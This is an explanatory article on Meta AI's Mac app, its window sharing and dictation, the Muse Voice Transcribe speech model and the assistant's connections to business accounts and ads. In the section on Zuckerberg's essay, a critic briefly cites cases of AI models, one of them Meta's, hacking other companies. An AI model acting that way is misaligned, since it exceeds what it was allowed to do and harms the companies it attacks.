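# The Meta AI Mac app and Meta's work tools for businesses and creators

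## Meta AI before the Mac app

Meta AI is the general-purpose assistant of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. On 19 August 2026 Meta released a beta Mac app that lets users share an open window with the assistant and dictate text into any application. The same release connected Meta AI to Facebook and Instagram statistics, Meta's advertising system and Google Workspace, Google's suite of office services. The Workspace connection requires a professional account, which businesses and creators set up on Facebook or Instagram to see how their posts perform. According to Engadget's *Meta AI now has a dedicated desktop app for Mac*, the app is part of a wider push for AI tools for business owners and creators who depend on Facebook and Instagram. Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* (2026) noted that the connections also work in the phone app and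 on the web, so most of the tools don't require a Mac. The app is free, and a paid subscription, Meta One, raises the usage limits.

### From the social apps to the phone

Before Meta offered an assistant for business, it showed new AI features for ordinary users of Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp in the autumn of 2023. A week later it gave advertisers a separate set of tools that generated images and text inside Ads Manager, the self-service system businesses use to run ads on Meta's platforms. The tools cost nothing extra, and Fortune (2023) expected them to bring video and image ads within reach of family shops, building contractors and influencers.

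In April 2025 Meta released a phone app for Meta AI, its assistant, which was already available in Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and Facebook. According to MacRumors' *Meta Launches New AI App*, the app ran on Llama 4, then Meta's newest language model, and centred on spoken conversation, which users could continue while using other apps. It asked new users personal questions and remembered facts about them. It also drew on their Meta profiles and the posts they engaged with, though only for users in the United States and Canada, according to Engadget's *Meta's ChatGPT competitor includes conversational voice chat and a social feed*.

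Little in the app was for work. A feed called Discover let people publish their prompts for others to browse and alter. The app also replaced Meta View, the older companion app for Ray-Ban Meta glasses, and Meta automatically transferred the owners' photos and settings. VentureBeat judged the app more a consumer product than a business one, which seems fair. Sixteen months later, Meta was offering the same assistant to shops and creators for studying their sales campaigns.

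### Muse Spark replaces Llama

Between those two dates, Meta changed the model behind Meta AI. Llama 4 had been poorly received, and Meta later admitted that it had raised some of the published benchmark scores by using special versions it never released. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in June 2025 Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in Scale AI and hired its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. Wang took charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which rebuilt Meta's models from scratch.

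The unit's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026. It took over immediately in the Meta AI phone app and on the web, and the social apps and glasses were to follow within weeks. Muse Spark was Meta's first reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in steps and can switch strategy when one fails, whereas Llama had answered straight away. It can also use other software and split a task among several "subagents" that work in parallel. Anyone could download the Llama models and run them on their own machines, but Meta kept Muse Spark closed, and at first it ran almost entirely inside Meta's own products.

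Meta's published scores put Muse Spark near the front of the field that April. The model scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level reasoning, while the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored between 92.7% and 94.3%. On HealthBench Hard, a medical test, it scored 42.8%, higher than all of them. Meta acknowledged weaknesses in "long-horizon agentic systems and coding workflows", meaning long tasks with many steps and programming.

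Fortune (2026) reported a public preview of Muse Spark 1.1 in July, for which Zuckerberg promised "aggressive pricing" against OpenAI and Anthropic. Version 1.2 followed on 5 August and version 1.3 on 2 September. Meta said version 1.3 was significantly better at coding and agentic work, the two areas it had identified as weak in April.

The assistant gained features over the same months, according to Hall in *Meta AI is now available as a more capable desktop app*. In May, Meta made its voice conversations more natural and let it answer questions about what a phone's camera was pointing at. In July, Meta added image generation to Meta AI, WhatsApp and Instagram. As part of this, it let people apply AI generation and editing to photos that others had posted publicly on Instagram, without asking the people who posted them. Many Instagram users were furious, and Meta soon withdrew a feature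 that made images from public posts.

Meta released Muse Code, a coding agent for professional programmers, in beta alongside Muse Spark 1.2. It runs in the terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. According to Hall (2026), in *Meta launches Muse Code AI coding agent for macOS and Linux*, it plans changes to a large body of code, writes them and checks the results, while helper agents stay active in the background throughout the session. It keeps a log on the user's machine of every model call, edit and approval, so it can resume work after a crash. Meta also offers a "contributor tier", a steep discount for developers who let Meta use their work to improve its models. Wang told Axios, in *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, that a "meaningful double digit" percentage of coders were choosing it. This is some evidence that many professionals will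 trade work data for a lower price when the terms are explicit, but it is weaker evidence about a bakery or a make-up artist, whose files may also hold customers' details.

### Chatbot, connected assistant and agent

Meta has used the word "agent" loosely for years. In April 2023 Zuckerberg promised agents for "billions of people", but his examples, according to Fortune (2023), were customer-support bots and animated characters in virtual worlds. Three years later, on the earnings call covered in Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is working on AI agents*, he used the word more precisely, distinguishing Meta AI "as an assistant" from agents that take on a user's goals and "work day and night" at them.

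Suppose the owner of a bakery wants a report on how last month's Instagram posts did.

With a plain chatbot, she has to open Instagram's statistics, copy the figures for each post into the chat and ask for a summary. If she leaves the figures out, she gets general advice about bakeries on Instagram, because the chatbot has no access to her account.

A connected assistant fetches the figures itself, once the bakery owner has authorised it to read her account. Meta AI became a connected assistant in August 2026. Axios printed one of Meta's sample prompts, in which the user asks which types of content worked best on their Instagram account over the last month and requests a report every Monday. The bakery owner then reads the report and decides what to do. Meta AI can also turn its findings into documents and spreadsheets and set reminders, according to *Meta adds AI-powered assistant for SMB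 owners* (Hutchinson, 2026), where "SMB" means small and medium-sized businesses.

An agent would start from her goal, such as getting more orders for birthday cakes, and carry out the steps to reach it. It might collect the figures, find that videos did better than photographs, put the comparison in a spreadsheet, email that to her business partner and schedule next month's posts to match, checking its own results as it went. Mistakes can do more harm here, because an agent that misreads a number may email the error to her partner before she sees it, while a chatbot would only show her a wrong sentence, which she may well catch.

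These categories overlap, since a tool that sends a report every Monday without a new request already works somewhat like an agent. At launch, the Mac app lacked computer control, the ability to operate other programs by clicking and typing. Hall called its window sharing "context gathering rather than computer control for now", and *Meta AI Mac App Adds Screen Sharing, Business Tools* (Lojo, 2026) drew the same contrast with some competing tools. But an agent can also act without computer control, for example by sending mail through a connected account.

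### Zuckerberg's essay on personal agents

On 10 August 2026, nine days before the Mac app, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He had made nearly the same case in the *Wall Street Journal* two weeks earlier. He had also written about the essay's theme, "personal superintelligence", in a July 2025 post, which CBS News covered in *Mark Zuckerberg touts the potential of "personal superintelligence"*.

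Zuckerberg argues that superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability, should be available to as many people as possible rather than held by a few careful institutions. People's values conflict, he says, so no single system could be good to everyone, and it is safer to let many people with powerful AI check one another. For example, he argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now.

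This leads him to propose a product, a personal agent for everyone that works "24/7 on your behalf" on health, money, career and home. He writes that his own agent monitors his sleep and plans recipes for baking with his daughter. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people and set the price of extra computing power by auction. The agent would have a fully private mode in which even Meta could not see the user's information. He says little about business, except that he expects small numbers of people with such agents to run companies "at significant scale".

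He also redefines alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. For Meta it would mean that an agent shares its user's goals, not the company's, within legal and safety limits. He reasons that people will not adopt agents they distrust, so if billions of people come to use and scrutinise them, alignment to individuals will have been achieved. This is the weakest step in the essay, because people often adopt products that serve them poorly, out of habit or because their friends use them. Meta should know this from running social networks. The lawyer example is also limited, because it relies on both sides in a lawsuit having the same tools. Defenders against an engineered disease may not have tools equal to an attacker's. Zuckerberg partly concedes this when he calls for "additional humility" about biological risk.

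Critics answered within a day. In *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, cited recent cases of AI models, including one of Meta's, hacking other companies. He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg about open-source AI, which Meta had returned to that same day with Muse Glimmer, a model that runs on a personal computer. But Lane said only Meta would benefit if everyone used its systems. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relations with technology at MIT, called Zuckerberg's picture of family life "dystopian" in an interview for *Zuckerberg's vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

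The essay is not much help as a guide to the Mac app. Osmonbekov observed that its emphasis on domestic life set Meta apart from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose agents do office work. PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, found no mention in the essay of advertising, Facebook or Instagram, all of which Meta connected to its assistant the following week.

The essay also does not contain the phrase "run your whole business", which reporters often use to describe Meta's plans for its agents. Zuckerberg said it in June 2026 about Meta Business Agent, a tool that deals with a company's customers in Meta's messaging apps. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg wants Meta agents to "run your whole business"* quotes him more fully as saying that the agents would "eventually help you run your whole business". He added that Meta's models would have to improve first. Without "eventually" and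 "help", a distant aim reads almost like a product description.

### Meta AI, Muse Spark and the Muse agent

Meta's names are easy to confuse, especially since September 2026, when the company gave the name Muse to a separate product. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes that product as a "secure, private personal AI agent" that suggests ideas and helps people meet their goals. Zuckerberg had promised this agent in the spring, saying Meta would build it on Muse Spark.

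| Name | What it is | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | The general assistant | Phone app April 2025; Mac app (beta) 19 August 2026 |
| Muse Spark | The family of language models behind Meta AI and the Muse agent | 8 April 2026; version 1.3 on 2 September 2026 |
| Muse agent | A personal agent with its own apps | 8 September 2026; Mac app 17 September 2026 |
| Muse Code | A coding agent for programmers | Beta 5 August 2026 |
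| Muse Glimmer | An open model for personal computers | 10 August 2026 |

Press coverage has not always distinguished the Meta AI app from the Muse app. The headline *Meta AI launches Muse personal agent, including apps for iPhone and Mac* (Hall, 2026) uses "Meta AI" as the name of the company that made the agent. *Meta AI for Mac and Muse* (Tsai, 2026) reprints part of a TechCrunch report that calls Muse an "AI assistant app". By late September, a Mac owner could install both. The Meta AI app answers questions about a window the user chooses to share, while the Muse app can work with the files, messages, calendar, notes and mail on the Mac.

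## What the Mac app does: shortcut, window sharing and dictation

The Mac app lets users open Meta AI from any program with a keyboard shortcut. Most of the app's functions also exist on the phone and the web. Ravi Teja KNTS lists two desktop-only functions in *Meta AI gets a Mac app that can see your screen*: window sharing and system-wide dictation. The shortcut is also specific to the Mac app.

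### A small native app

Meta released the app as version 1.0 beta. It takes up 16 MB once installed and requires macOS 15 (2024) or later. It also requires a Mac with Apple silicon, the Apple-designed processors that began replacing Intel's in late 2020. Hall, who inspected the app for the Apple news site 9to5Mac, reported these requirements. Meta had not published any, according to KNTS.

Hall found that the app is native, meaning Meta wrote it for macOS with AppKit and SwiftUI, Apple's toolkits for building windows, menus and buttons. Many companies instead use Electron, a framework that runs an app as a web page inside a bundled copy of the Chrome browser's engine. Electron lets them write an app once for Mac, Windows and Linux, but the bundled engine usually takes up more than 100 MB. Meta's app also shows some chat content as web pages, but it uses WebKit, the Safari engine that every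 Mac already has, which helps explain why the app is so small.

John Gruber (2026), who has covered Mac software on his blog Daring Fireball for more than twenty years, was mildly approving. He said the app "passes the Settings window sniff test" because it has a real Settings window. Web-based apps often put their settings on a page inside the main window, which long-time Mac users take as a sign that the developers had another system in mind. Hall thought the Mac-specific shortcuts made the app "more robust" than Meta AI's phone app. Both men were judging how Meta had built the app, and neither reported how well it answered questions about a shared window or how accurately it took dictation.

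Good construction is also weak evidence that an app behaves well. In Daring Fireball's *Google’s Gemini Mac App Is Native, in a Distinctly Google Way* (2026), Gruber objected that Google's app, though native, installs a helper that starts at login and an updater that can run in the background at any time. He preferred ChatGPT's app to Gemini's and Claude's. In *Why is ChatGPT for Mac So Good?*, Pike attributes that app's quality to its makers' care and names several Electron apps he finds delightful, including Figma and Linear.

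Meta's app is available from Meta's website but not from the Mac App Store. Apple requires apps in the store to run in a sandbox, which confines an app largely to its own files and those the user opens with it. An app that reads the text in other programs' windows, or types into them, generally can't work in a sandbox, because much of the sandbox's purpose is to isolate apps from one another. Gruber gives this as the reason the ChatGPT and Claude apps aren't in the store either.

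Because the app is outside the Mac App Store, it doesn't go through the review that Apple's staff give store apps and their updates. An app from a website normally has to pass only an automated scan for malicious code before macOS will open it without a warning. After that, the user's main protection is the ability to grant or refuse macOS permissions, which matter a good deal for window sharing.

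Meta's link still read "Download for Mac (Beta)" when Gruber wrote about it on 6 September. It is unclear whether Meta had dropped the label by December 2026. Meta launched the desktop app only for the Mac, and it is unclear whether a Windows version exists. Gruber remarked that the company seems keener on native apps for the Mac than for Windows.

### The composer and the sidebar

Pressing Option-Space opens Quick Invoke, a small text box that floats over the current program, much as Command-Space opens Apple's Spotlight search. Users can type a question there without finding a browser tab. They can also hide the app's Dock icon and rely on the shortcut.

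The shortcut saves the bakery owner a few seconds each time. If she is answering a customer's complaint in Mail, she can ask Meta AI for more tactful wording while keeping the complaint in view. She could do the same on the web with more clicking, so the shortcut mostly affects how often she bothers to ask.

The main window resembles those of other chatbots. Hall lists a sidebar with past conversations, a Media section, scheduled tasks, "Artifacts" and "About Me". In AI apps, artifacts are usually finished pieces of work, such as documents or tables, that the assistant keeps separate from the conversation. Scheduled tasks cover recurring briefings and reminders, and "About Me" is for personalisation.

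Users can also attach files, generate media and switch among "thinking modes", which in reasoning models such as Muse Spark typically set how long the model works on a problem before answering. A quick mode is enough for rewording an email, but a slower one may be worth using to compare three months of sales.

### How window sharing works

Before sharing a window, the user has to grant the app two permissions in the Mac's system settings.

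An app needs the Screen Recording permission to capture other programs' windows. The permission covers the whole display, so the app can technically capture any window whenever it is running, including windows the user never chose to share.

The Accessibility permission lets an app read the individual elements on the screen, such as the words in a text field, the label on a button or the rows of a table, rather than just an image of them. Apple created it for assistive software, such as programs that read the screen aloud to blind people. Some of that software must also operate the computer for people who can't use a mouse, so the same permission lets an app press buttons and type into fields.

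Once both permissions are on, the user picks a window and asks a question. The app then reads the window's visible text and takes a screenshot "for the next question", in Hall's words. By this description, Meta AI gets a single capture with the question, not a running video of the user's work. If the bakery owner edits the window afterwards, the capture won't show the change. It also won't include the lower half of a long contract unless she scrolls to it first.

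The text and the screenshot give the model different information. Suppose she shares a draft advertisement for birthday cakes. The text gives the model the exact price and spelling, which it could misread from small type in a picture. The screenshot shows that the price sits across the middle of the cake and that the white letters don't show up against the icing. It also captures words in a photograph, which Accessibility often can't supply because the Mac holds them only as an image. According to Engadget, Meta said businesses could share their screens to get guidance on writing advertisements and posts.

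The app has to send its captures to Meta's servers, since a language model as capable as Muse Spark would not fit into 16 MB. Choosing one window keeps the rest of the desktop out of the capture, but that window can still show more than the question needs. If the owner shares an order form to ask about its layout, the capture may include a customer's name and address.

The app can't control the computer, so the bakery owner has to put any headline it suggests into the advertisement herself. The ChatGPT and Claude desktop apps can do this step for her by operating other programs, as the technology site Thurrott pointed out when Meta's app came out.

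The permissions would allow the app to do more than it does now. Accessibility lets an app click and type as well as read, and macOS has no read-only setting. The present limit therefore depends on what Meta chooses to build. If Meta added computer control in an update, people who had turned on Accessibility for window sharing might not see a new request from macOS. A cautious user can turn the permissions off between uses, but window sharing won't work until they are back on.

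### Dictation in any application

To dictate, the user clicks where the text should go, holds down a shortcut and speaks. A speech model turns the speech into text, and the app inserts it at the cursor. iClarified's *Meta Launches Meta AI Mac App With Window Sharing and Dictation* (2026) lists Mail, documents and code editors as places where this works. By 1 September the shortcut was the Fn key, according to Hall's *Meta launches Muse Voice Transcribe for real-time voice dictation on Mac*.

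With dictation, the speech model lets the user speak text instead of typing it, whereas in the spoken conversations in Meta's phone app, the assistant listens to a question and talks back. The bakery owner can dictate a reply to a supplier straight into an email. The mail program doesn't have to support Meta AI, and the supplier doesn't have to know about it.

Meta was late to offer dictation on the Mac. Macs have had it built in for more than a decade, and on recent models Apple's version can transcribe many languages on the device. MENA Startup Digest's *Meta Launches Mac App With System-Wide Dictation and Business AI Tools* names Wispr Flow, Superwhisper and Monologue as earlier tools of the same kind, and notes that Google had recently added system-wide dictation to Gemini's Mac app. Meta's version therefore has to compete on transcription quality or on the convenience of being part of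 an app that people installed for another purpose.

Dictation very probably needs an internet connection, because Meta offers its speech model as an online service and has not released the weights, the files others would need to run it themselves (van Weelie, 2026, *Meta launches Muse Voice Transcribe*). The recording would then travel to a server, and the user would have to trust both the server and the route to it. According to a report that Tsai reprints, the security researcher Patrick Wardle found that the route was the weak point in Meta's separate Muse agent, because other software on the Mac could redirect dictation to an attacker.

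### Muse Voice Transcribe

Meta Superintelligence Labs released the speech model, Muse Voice Transcribe, on 1 September 2026, thirteen days after the Mac app. By that day, the model already powered dictation in both the app and Muse Code. Developers can build it into their own products for $3 per 1,000 minutes of audio, or 18 cents an hour.

Muse Voice Transcribe is a streaming model, which means it produces text while the person is still speaking. Transcribing a finished recording is easier, because the model can use the end of a sentence to interpret the beginning. After only the first four words of "we need more flour for the bread", a streaming model can't distinguish "flour" from "flower", so it has to guess or wait. Many streaming models first output "partial" text, which they may still correct, and then "final" text, which they won't change.

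Developers often balance guessing against waiting by fixing in advance how much speech the model receives before it writes. Meta's model instead adjusts the wait for each word, a method the company calls "adaptive delay". Ideally it would write "we need more" at once and hold back the next word until the speaker had mentioned the bread. Easy speech then appears quickly, and the user waits only when more context would help the model pick the right word.

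Meta trained the model on more than 70 languages but had validated only 25 of them at launch, so speakers of the others have less reason to expect good results. Eastern Mirror's *Meta launches Muse Voice Transcribe with native support for five Indian languages* reports that the model also handles code-switching, or moving between languages while speaking. Meta says it can follow a switch in the middle of a sentence. This could matter more to some small businesses than a slightly lower error rate. For example, a shop owner who mixes Hindi and English all day would not have to change a language setting each time.

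Dictation software often gets names and trade terms wrong. iGeeksBlog's *Meta launches Muse Voice Transcribe for real-time dictation on Mac* explains that the model accepts hints about the language, the context and particular keywords. A developer writing software for bakeries could supply "ganache" and "couverture" in advance, so that the model would be more likely to recognise them.

The model can also label who said what (speaker diarization) and detect when a speaker has finished (endpointing). Meta says it can separate more than 20 voices in recordings that last over an hour. These abilities do little for someone dictating an email on the Mac, who is normally the only speaker and marks the end by letting go of the key. Van Weelie sees a market for these functions in call centres, meeting software and voice agents, which until now have often combined three separate models to do the same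 work.

According to Meta's documentation, as summarised in BibiGPT's *Muse Voice Transcribe Explained*, the model gives a time for each speaker's turn but not for each word. Creators who want captions that highlight each word as it is spoken would need another tool to time the words.

### Measuring accuracy and delay

The usual measure of a transcript is its word error rate. A tester compares the model's text with a transcript that people have checked and counts three kinds of mistake: substitutions (S), where the model writes the wrong word; deletions (D), where it leaves a word out; and insertions (I), where it adds one. The tester then divides the total by the number of words in the checked transcript (N):

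Word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N

Suppose the bakery owner says "please move the birthday cake order to Friday at noon" and the model writes "please move birthday cake order to Friday at about nine". The model deleted "the", inserted "about" and substituted "nine" for "noon", so the word error rate is 3 errors ÷ 10 words, or 30%. All three mistakes count the same, although leaving out "the" is harmless and writing "nine" makes the cake due three hours early.

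Muse Voice Transcribe had a word error rate of 3.1% in its final text, according to a chart from Meta that BibiGPT cites from VentureBeat. The figure is for a streaming test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and Meta said it put the model first on the leaderboard on 1 September. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the test in June, these were some of the best results for accuracy and speed:

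| Model | Word error rate, final text | Delay after the speaker stops |
|---|---|---|
| Cartesia Ink-2 (detects the end of speech itself) | 3.59% | 0.21 seconds |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 Realtime | 3.64% | 0.14 seconds |
| Cartesia Ink-2 (an outside program detects the end) | 3.66% | 0.09 seconds |
| Deepgram Flux | 7.36% | 0.02 seconds |

Meta's lead over June's best result is about half a percentage point. In a 200-word email, that means roughly six errors instead of seven, which few people would notice. Deepgram Flux would make about fifteen errors in the same email, a more noticeable difference, but it responds almost instantly. That speed is more useful for a voice agent on the telephone, where pauses sound unnatural, than for someone writing a letter.

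Meta's price is also low for the accuracy. In June, streaming services cost between $2 and $17 per 1,000 minutes, and the cheapest, Soniox, had an error rate of 11.9%. ElevenLabs charged $6.50, more than twice what Meta charged three months later. Mac users don't pay by the minute for dictation, so the price matters mainly to developers.

Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* explains how the company times the delay. The company plays the audio to each service at normal speed while a separate program detects the end of speech. It then measures the time from that moment until the next final text arrives, including network time. If a service has already sent its final text by the end of speech, the company uses the most recent one.

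BibiGPT gives a delay of 80 milliseconds for streaming recognition with Meta's model, but doesn't tie the figure to this test. In streaming models, such a number often describes how much audio the model takes in at a time, rather than the wait a user notices. For example, Artificial Analysis measured a delay of 0.04 seconds for the first partial text from an Nvidia speech model with "80ms" in its name. Meta's 80 milliseconds therefore can't be assumed to measure the same thing as the delays in the table.

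The test, which uses about eight hours of audio, is a fairly good measure of accuracy. Half of the score comes from 469 clips of the kind of speech people direct at voice agents, such as asking for a payment plan or adjusting the lights at home. Artificial Analysis keeps these clips private, which makes it hard for a company to train a model on them. A quarter of the score comes from speeches in the European Parliament and a quarter from six corporate earnings calls, which are full of technical terms and people talking over one another.

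Before scoring, Artificial Analysis removes capitalization, most punctuation and filler words such as "um", and treats "twenty-five" and "25" as equal. This is fair when comparing models that format text differently. But a model could score 3.1% and still misplace many of the commas and paragraph breaks that someone dictating an email needs.

The test also favors word-for-word transcripts. In one sample clip, a caller makes a mistake while spelling out an account number, says "excuse me" and starts again, and the checked transcript keeps the mistake. Someone dictating a letter would usually want it removed, so the most faithful transcript can leave more editing to do. The parliamentary recordings are also in English, and the scoring rules are for English text, so the result is a poor guide to performance in Meta's other validated languages.

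Meta's claim about speaker labels goes beyond what Artificial Analysis tests. Artificial Analysis measures speaker labeling separately, by the share of words a model assigns to the wrong person or to nobody. If a model assigns 12 words of a 200-word conversation to the wrong speaker and 4 to nobody, its error rate is 8%. The test conversations have two to eight speakers and last two to nine minutes, so even a top score would not confirm that a model can separate 20 voices over an hour.

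Two days after Meta's release, Microsoft published its own speech model. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026) reports first place on the FLEURS test, with an average word error rate of 5.2% across 60 languages. Both companies could claim first place because they cited different tests. Microsoft's higher error rate doesn't mean its model is worse than Meta's, because the average includes many languages for which developers have far less recorded speech to train on than they have for English.

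## Meta's case: an assistant connected to a business's own accounts

Meta's main argument for using Meta AI at work is that the assistant has access to data on how a business is doing on Facebook and Instagram. In its post of 19 August, which Engadget quotes, Meta said answers could draw on "the context only Meta has, like your account engagement and ad performance".

Zuckerberg had already made this argument about agents in general. On Meta's fourth-quarter earnings call, he said much of their value came from "the unique context that they can see", according to MediaPost's *Meta Rolls Out AI Business Assistant To All Advertisers, Agencies*. He meant people's history, interests and relationships. The August release applied the idea to a shop's posts, ads and files.

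An assistant plausibly gives better advice when it has the business's own figures, but Meta has offered little evidence of this. According to Marketing-Interactive's *Meta AI gets new tools to analyse and optimise ad campaigns*, Meta said early testers found the recommendations actionable because they drew on the testers' own content, results and audience. Meta is relaying praise for a product it sells, and advice can be easy to act on without making a business more money.

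An owner with a Windows PC can use the connections in a browser, and Thurrott reports that Meta has confirmed it is developing a Windows app. According to Fernandez (2026) in *Meta lets small businesses plug their own data into Meta AI*, Meta did not give a price for heavier use or name the countries where the connections were available.

### Facebook and Instagram statistics

Once the bakery owner connects her accounts, Meta AI can read the statistics for her organic posts, the ones she hasn't paid to promote. The statistics Marketing-Interactive lists are reach, saves, shares, comments and profile visits. Reach is the number of different people who saw a post. A save means someone bookmarked the post for later, and a profile visit means someone went on to view the bakery's page. Instagram gives detailed statistics only to professional accounts, but an ordinary user can switch to one for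 free in the settings.

These numbers are more useful together than separately. Suppose a photograph of a wedding cake reached 4,000 people and 10 of them saved it, while a video about icing reached 1,500 people and 120 saved it. The photograph ranks first by reach, but only 0.25% of the people who saw it saved it, compared with 8% for the video. Meta AI can work out these rates for months of posts and look for what the best ones have in common, which few bakers would do by hand.

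The assistant can then suggest what to publish next, but its suggestion may be based on a coincidence. If the icing video came out just before Easter, people may have saved it because they were about to bake, and a similar video in June would do worse. Many saves may also come from people in other cities who want to decorate their own cakes and will never buy one from her.

Meta AI can also compare the bakery with similar businesses, using their public posts and the public reactions to them. The owner might learn that other bakeries in her area post twice as often, or that none of them shows how it makes its cakes.

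The comparison is incomplete because the public can see a post's likes and comments but generally not its reach, saves or profile visits. If a rival's post has 300 likes and hers has 100, the rival may simply have more followers. A village bakery would also learn little from a national chain's posts, and Meta hasn't explained in any detail how the assistant decides which brands are comparable.

Reports of the launch describe Meta AI reading and interpreting this data, but not publishing posts or replying to comments, so the owner still does both herself.

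### Ad campaigns

Meta organizes ads into three levels. A campaign has a goal, such as website sales, and contains one or more ad sets. Each ad set has its own audience, schedule and usually its own budget, and contains the ads themselves, with their pictures and text.

Meta AI can look for problems at each level. It can review which audiences are producing results, find what the strongest ads have in common and flag ads that people have stopped responding to. It can also suggest changes to the campaign and to how the owner divides her budget. According to Hutchinson, its guidance refers to the business's own ads. This makes the guidance easier to check than general advice, because the owner can open the ad and see whether she agrees.

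Marketing-Interactive describes several uses, including one in which a business asks for a review of its last 90 days of advertising. Meta AI identifies what the best ad sets had in common, recommends changes for the next month and puts the analysis in a slide deck. For a business with a marketing agency, this could replace part of the monthly report. A baker who works alone probably doesn't need a deck, but might want one table showing how her money was spent.

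At launch, Meta AI appears to have advised on campaigns while the owner made the changes in Ads Manager. Press reports differ in how much they imply the assistant can do. EMARKETER's *Meta AI integrations give SMB advertisers a shortcut from insights to execution* has "execution" in its title, and The Next Web's *Meta launched a Mac app to put its AI to work* reports that the assistant can act on a business's data, but the actions they describe are analysing results, preparing files and running recurring tasks. Fernandez reports that Meta called the release a first step and named two other products, Business Agent and Business Assistant, as later stages that would automate parts of promotion.

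### Google Workspace and the question of calendars

The Workspace connection, which requires a professional account, brings in information from outside Meta. The bakery owner might keep her orders in a Google Sheet, her prices in a Doc and her customer emails in Gmail. Meta AI could compare the dates of her Instagram posts with the orders in the sheet. That comparison is closer to what she wants to know than the number of likes.

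Axios lists business email, calendars and documents among the things the connection covers. Marketing-Interactive names Gmail, Docs, Sheets and Slides but not Google Calendar, though it introduces its list with "including", so the list may not be complete.

Calendar access also predates the August release. MindStudio's *Meta AI Can Now Manage Your Calendar and Gmail* describes an earlier update that let Meta AI read a linked calendar and answer questions such as what is scheduled for next week. MindStudio sells AI software and its post is the only detailed account of that update, but it is consistent with Axios's reporting. Meta AI can very probably read Google calendars, but it is unclear whether they come with the Workspace connection or need a separate link.

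It is less clear what Meta AI can change in Workspace. MindStudio could confirm that the assistant read email and calendars, but not that it could draft or send messages. Meta's product chief, Naomi Gleit, wrote that it could turn its findings into "decks, docs, and spreadsheets". This could mean that it saves them in the user's Google account or only in Meta AI. An owner can check the permissions on Google's consent screen, which lists separately whether an app may view files, edit them or send mail. Axios noted that Meta's privacy policy lets the company use connected data to train AI and target ads.

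### An example with two ad sets

The figures in this example are invented. The bakery owner spends $500 in a month on ads for birthday cakes, which she sells through her website. She runs two ad sets, one for people who have visited the website and one for people nearby who haven't. She asks Meta AI how to divide next month's budget.

| Ad set | Spend | Purchases Meta reports | Cost per purchase |
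|---|---|---|---|
| Past visitors | $200 | 20 | $10 |
| New people nearby | $300 | 12 | $25 |
| Both | $500 | 32 | $15.63 |

An assistant with only this table would advise her to move money to the past visitors, where a purchase costs less than half as much. If she moved all of it and each purchase still cost $10, her $500 would bring in 50 purchases instead of 32.

An ad system typically credits an ad with a sale if the buyer clicked on it, or in some cases only saw it, within a set number of days before buying. The count therefore includes people who would have bought a cake anyway. Past visitors to the website are especially likely to be among them, since some visited because they already had a birthday coming up.

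Suppose 16 of the 20 past visitors would have ordered without seeing an ad, but only 2 of the 12 new people would have. Suppose also that the owner makes $35 on each cake before paying for advertising.

| Ad set | Sales the ads caused | Cost per extra sale | Gain or loss after ad costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past visitors | 4 | $50 | $60 loss |
| New people nearby | 10 | $30 | $50 gain |

The ad set that looked better was losing money. If the owner followed the advice and the same rates held, Meta would report 50 purchases next month, but the ads would have caused only 10 of them, down from 14. Her loss would grow from $10 to $150, even though her report would look better. This estimate is optimistic because the bakery has a limited number of past visitors, and showing them the same ads more often would probably bring in fewer new orders per dollar.

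She couldn't have seen the problem from the first table, because it doesn't show how many people would have bought anyway. A more capable model couldn't calculate that number from the same data either, although a good one would point out that it was missing.

The usual way to estimate how many sales ads caused is an experiment called a conversion lift study. The ad system randomly divides an audience into two groups and shows the ads to only one. If the groups are the same size, and 20 people in the group that saw the ads buy cakes compared with 16 in the other, the ads caused about 4 sales. An A/B test, which many advertisers know better, compares two versions of an ad. It doesn't measure how many sales the ads caused, because everyone in the test sees one of the versions.

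Lift studies are hard for small businesses because chance has a large effect on small numbers. Two groups of past visitors could easily differ by 4 purchases even if the ads did nothing. The gap between 12 and 2 among the new people would be harder to attribute to chance. A bakery with 32 reported sales a month may have to run a study for several months to learn much about its weaker ad set. Appalach AI's *Meta Opens AI Business Assistant to All Advertisers*, a post about the separate Meta assistant inside Ads Manager, complained that Meta hadn't explained how it handled businesses with so little data.

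### Meta opens its ads to other assistants

Meta's phrase "the context only Meta has" covers two kinds of data, account engagement and ad performance. By August 2026, the phrase was no longer true of ad performance, because Meta had been giving other companies' assistants access to that data since the spring.

Before then, connecting an assistant to Meta's ad system meant writing custom code or relying on someone else's. Early in 2026, Jon Loomer, who teaches advertisers how to use Meta's tools, reported that some advertisers had lost their accounts without explanation, presumably because they had used AI integrations that Meta hadn't approved. Less than two months later, on 29 April, Meta launched its own connectors. Loomer called this "whiplash" in *Meta Ads AI Connectors, App Usage Drops, and More* (2026) and decided to let others try the connectors first. Google and Amazon already had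 official connections of this kind, according to Navoto's *Meta MCP Integrations 2026*.

The connectors use MCP, an open standard for linking AI assistants to outside data and software. Meta's *Ads MCP Server* (2026) describes the server Meta runs at the other end, which works with any assistant that supports MCP. The server offers "tools" that each perform one kind of action, such as fetching a campaign's results.

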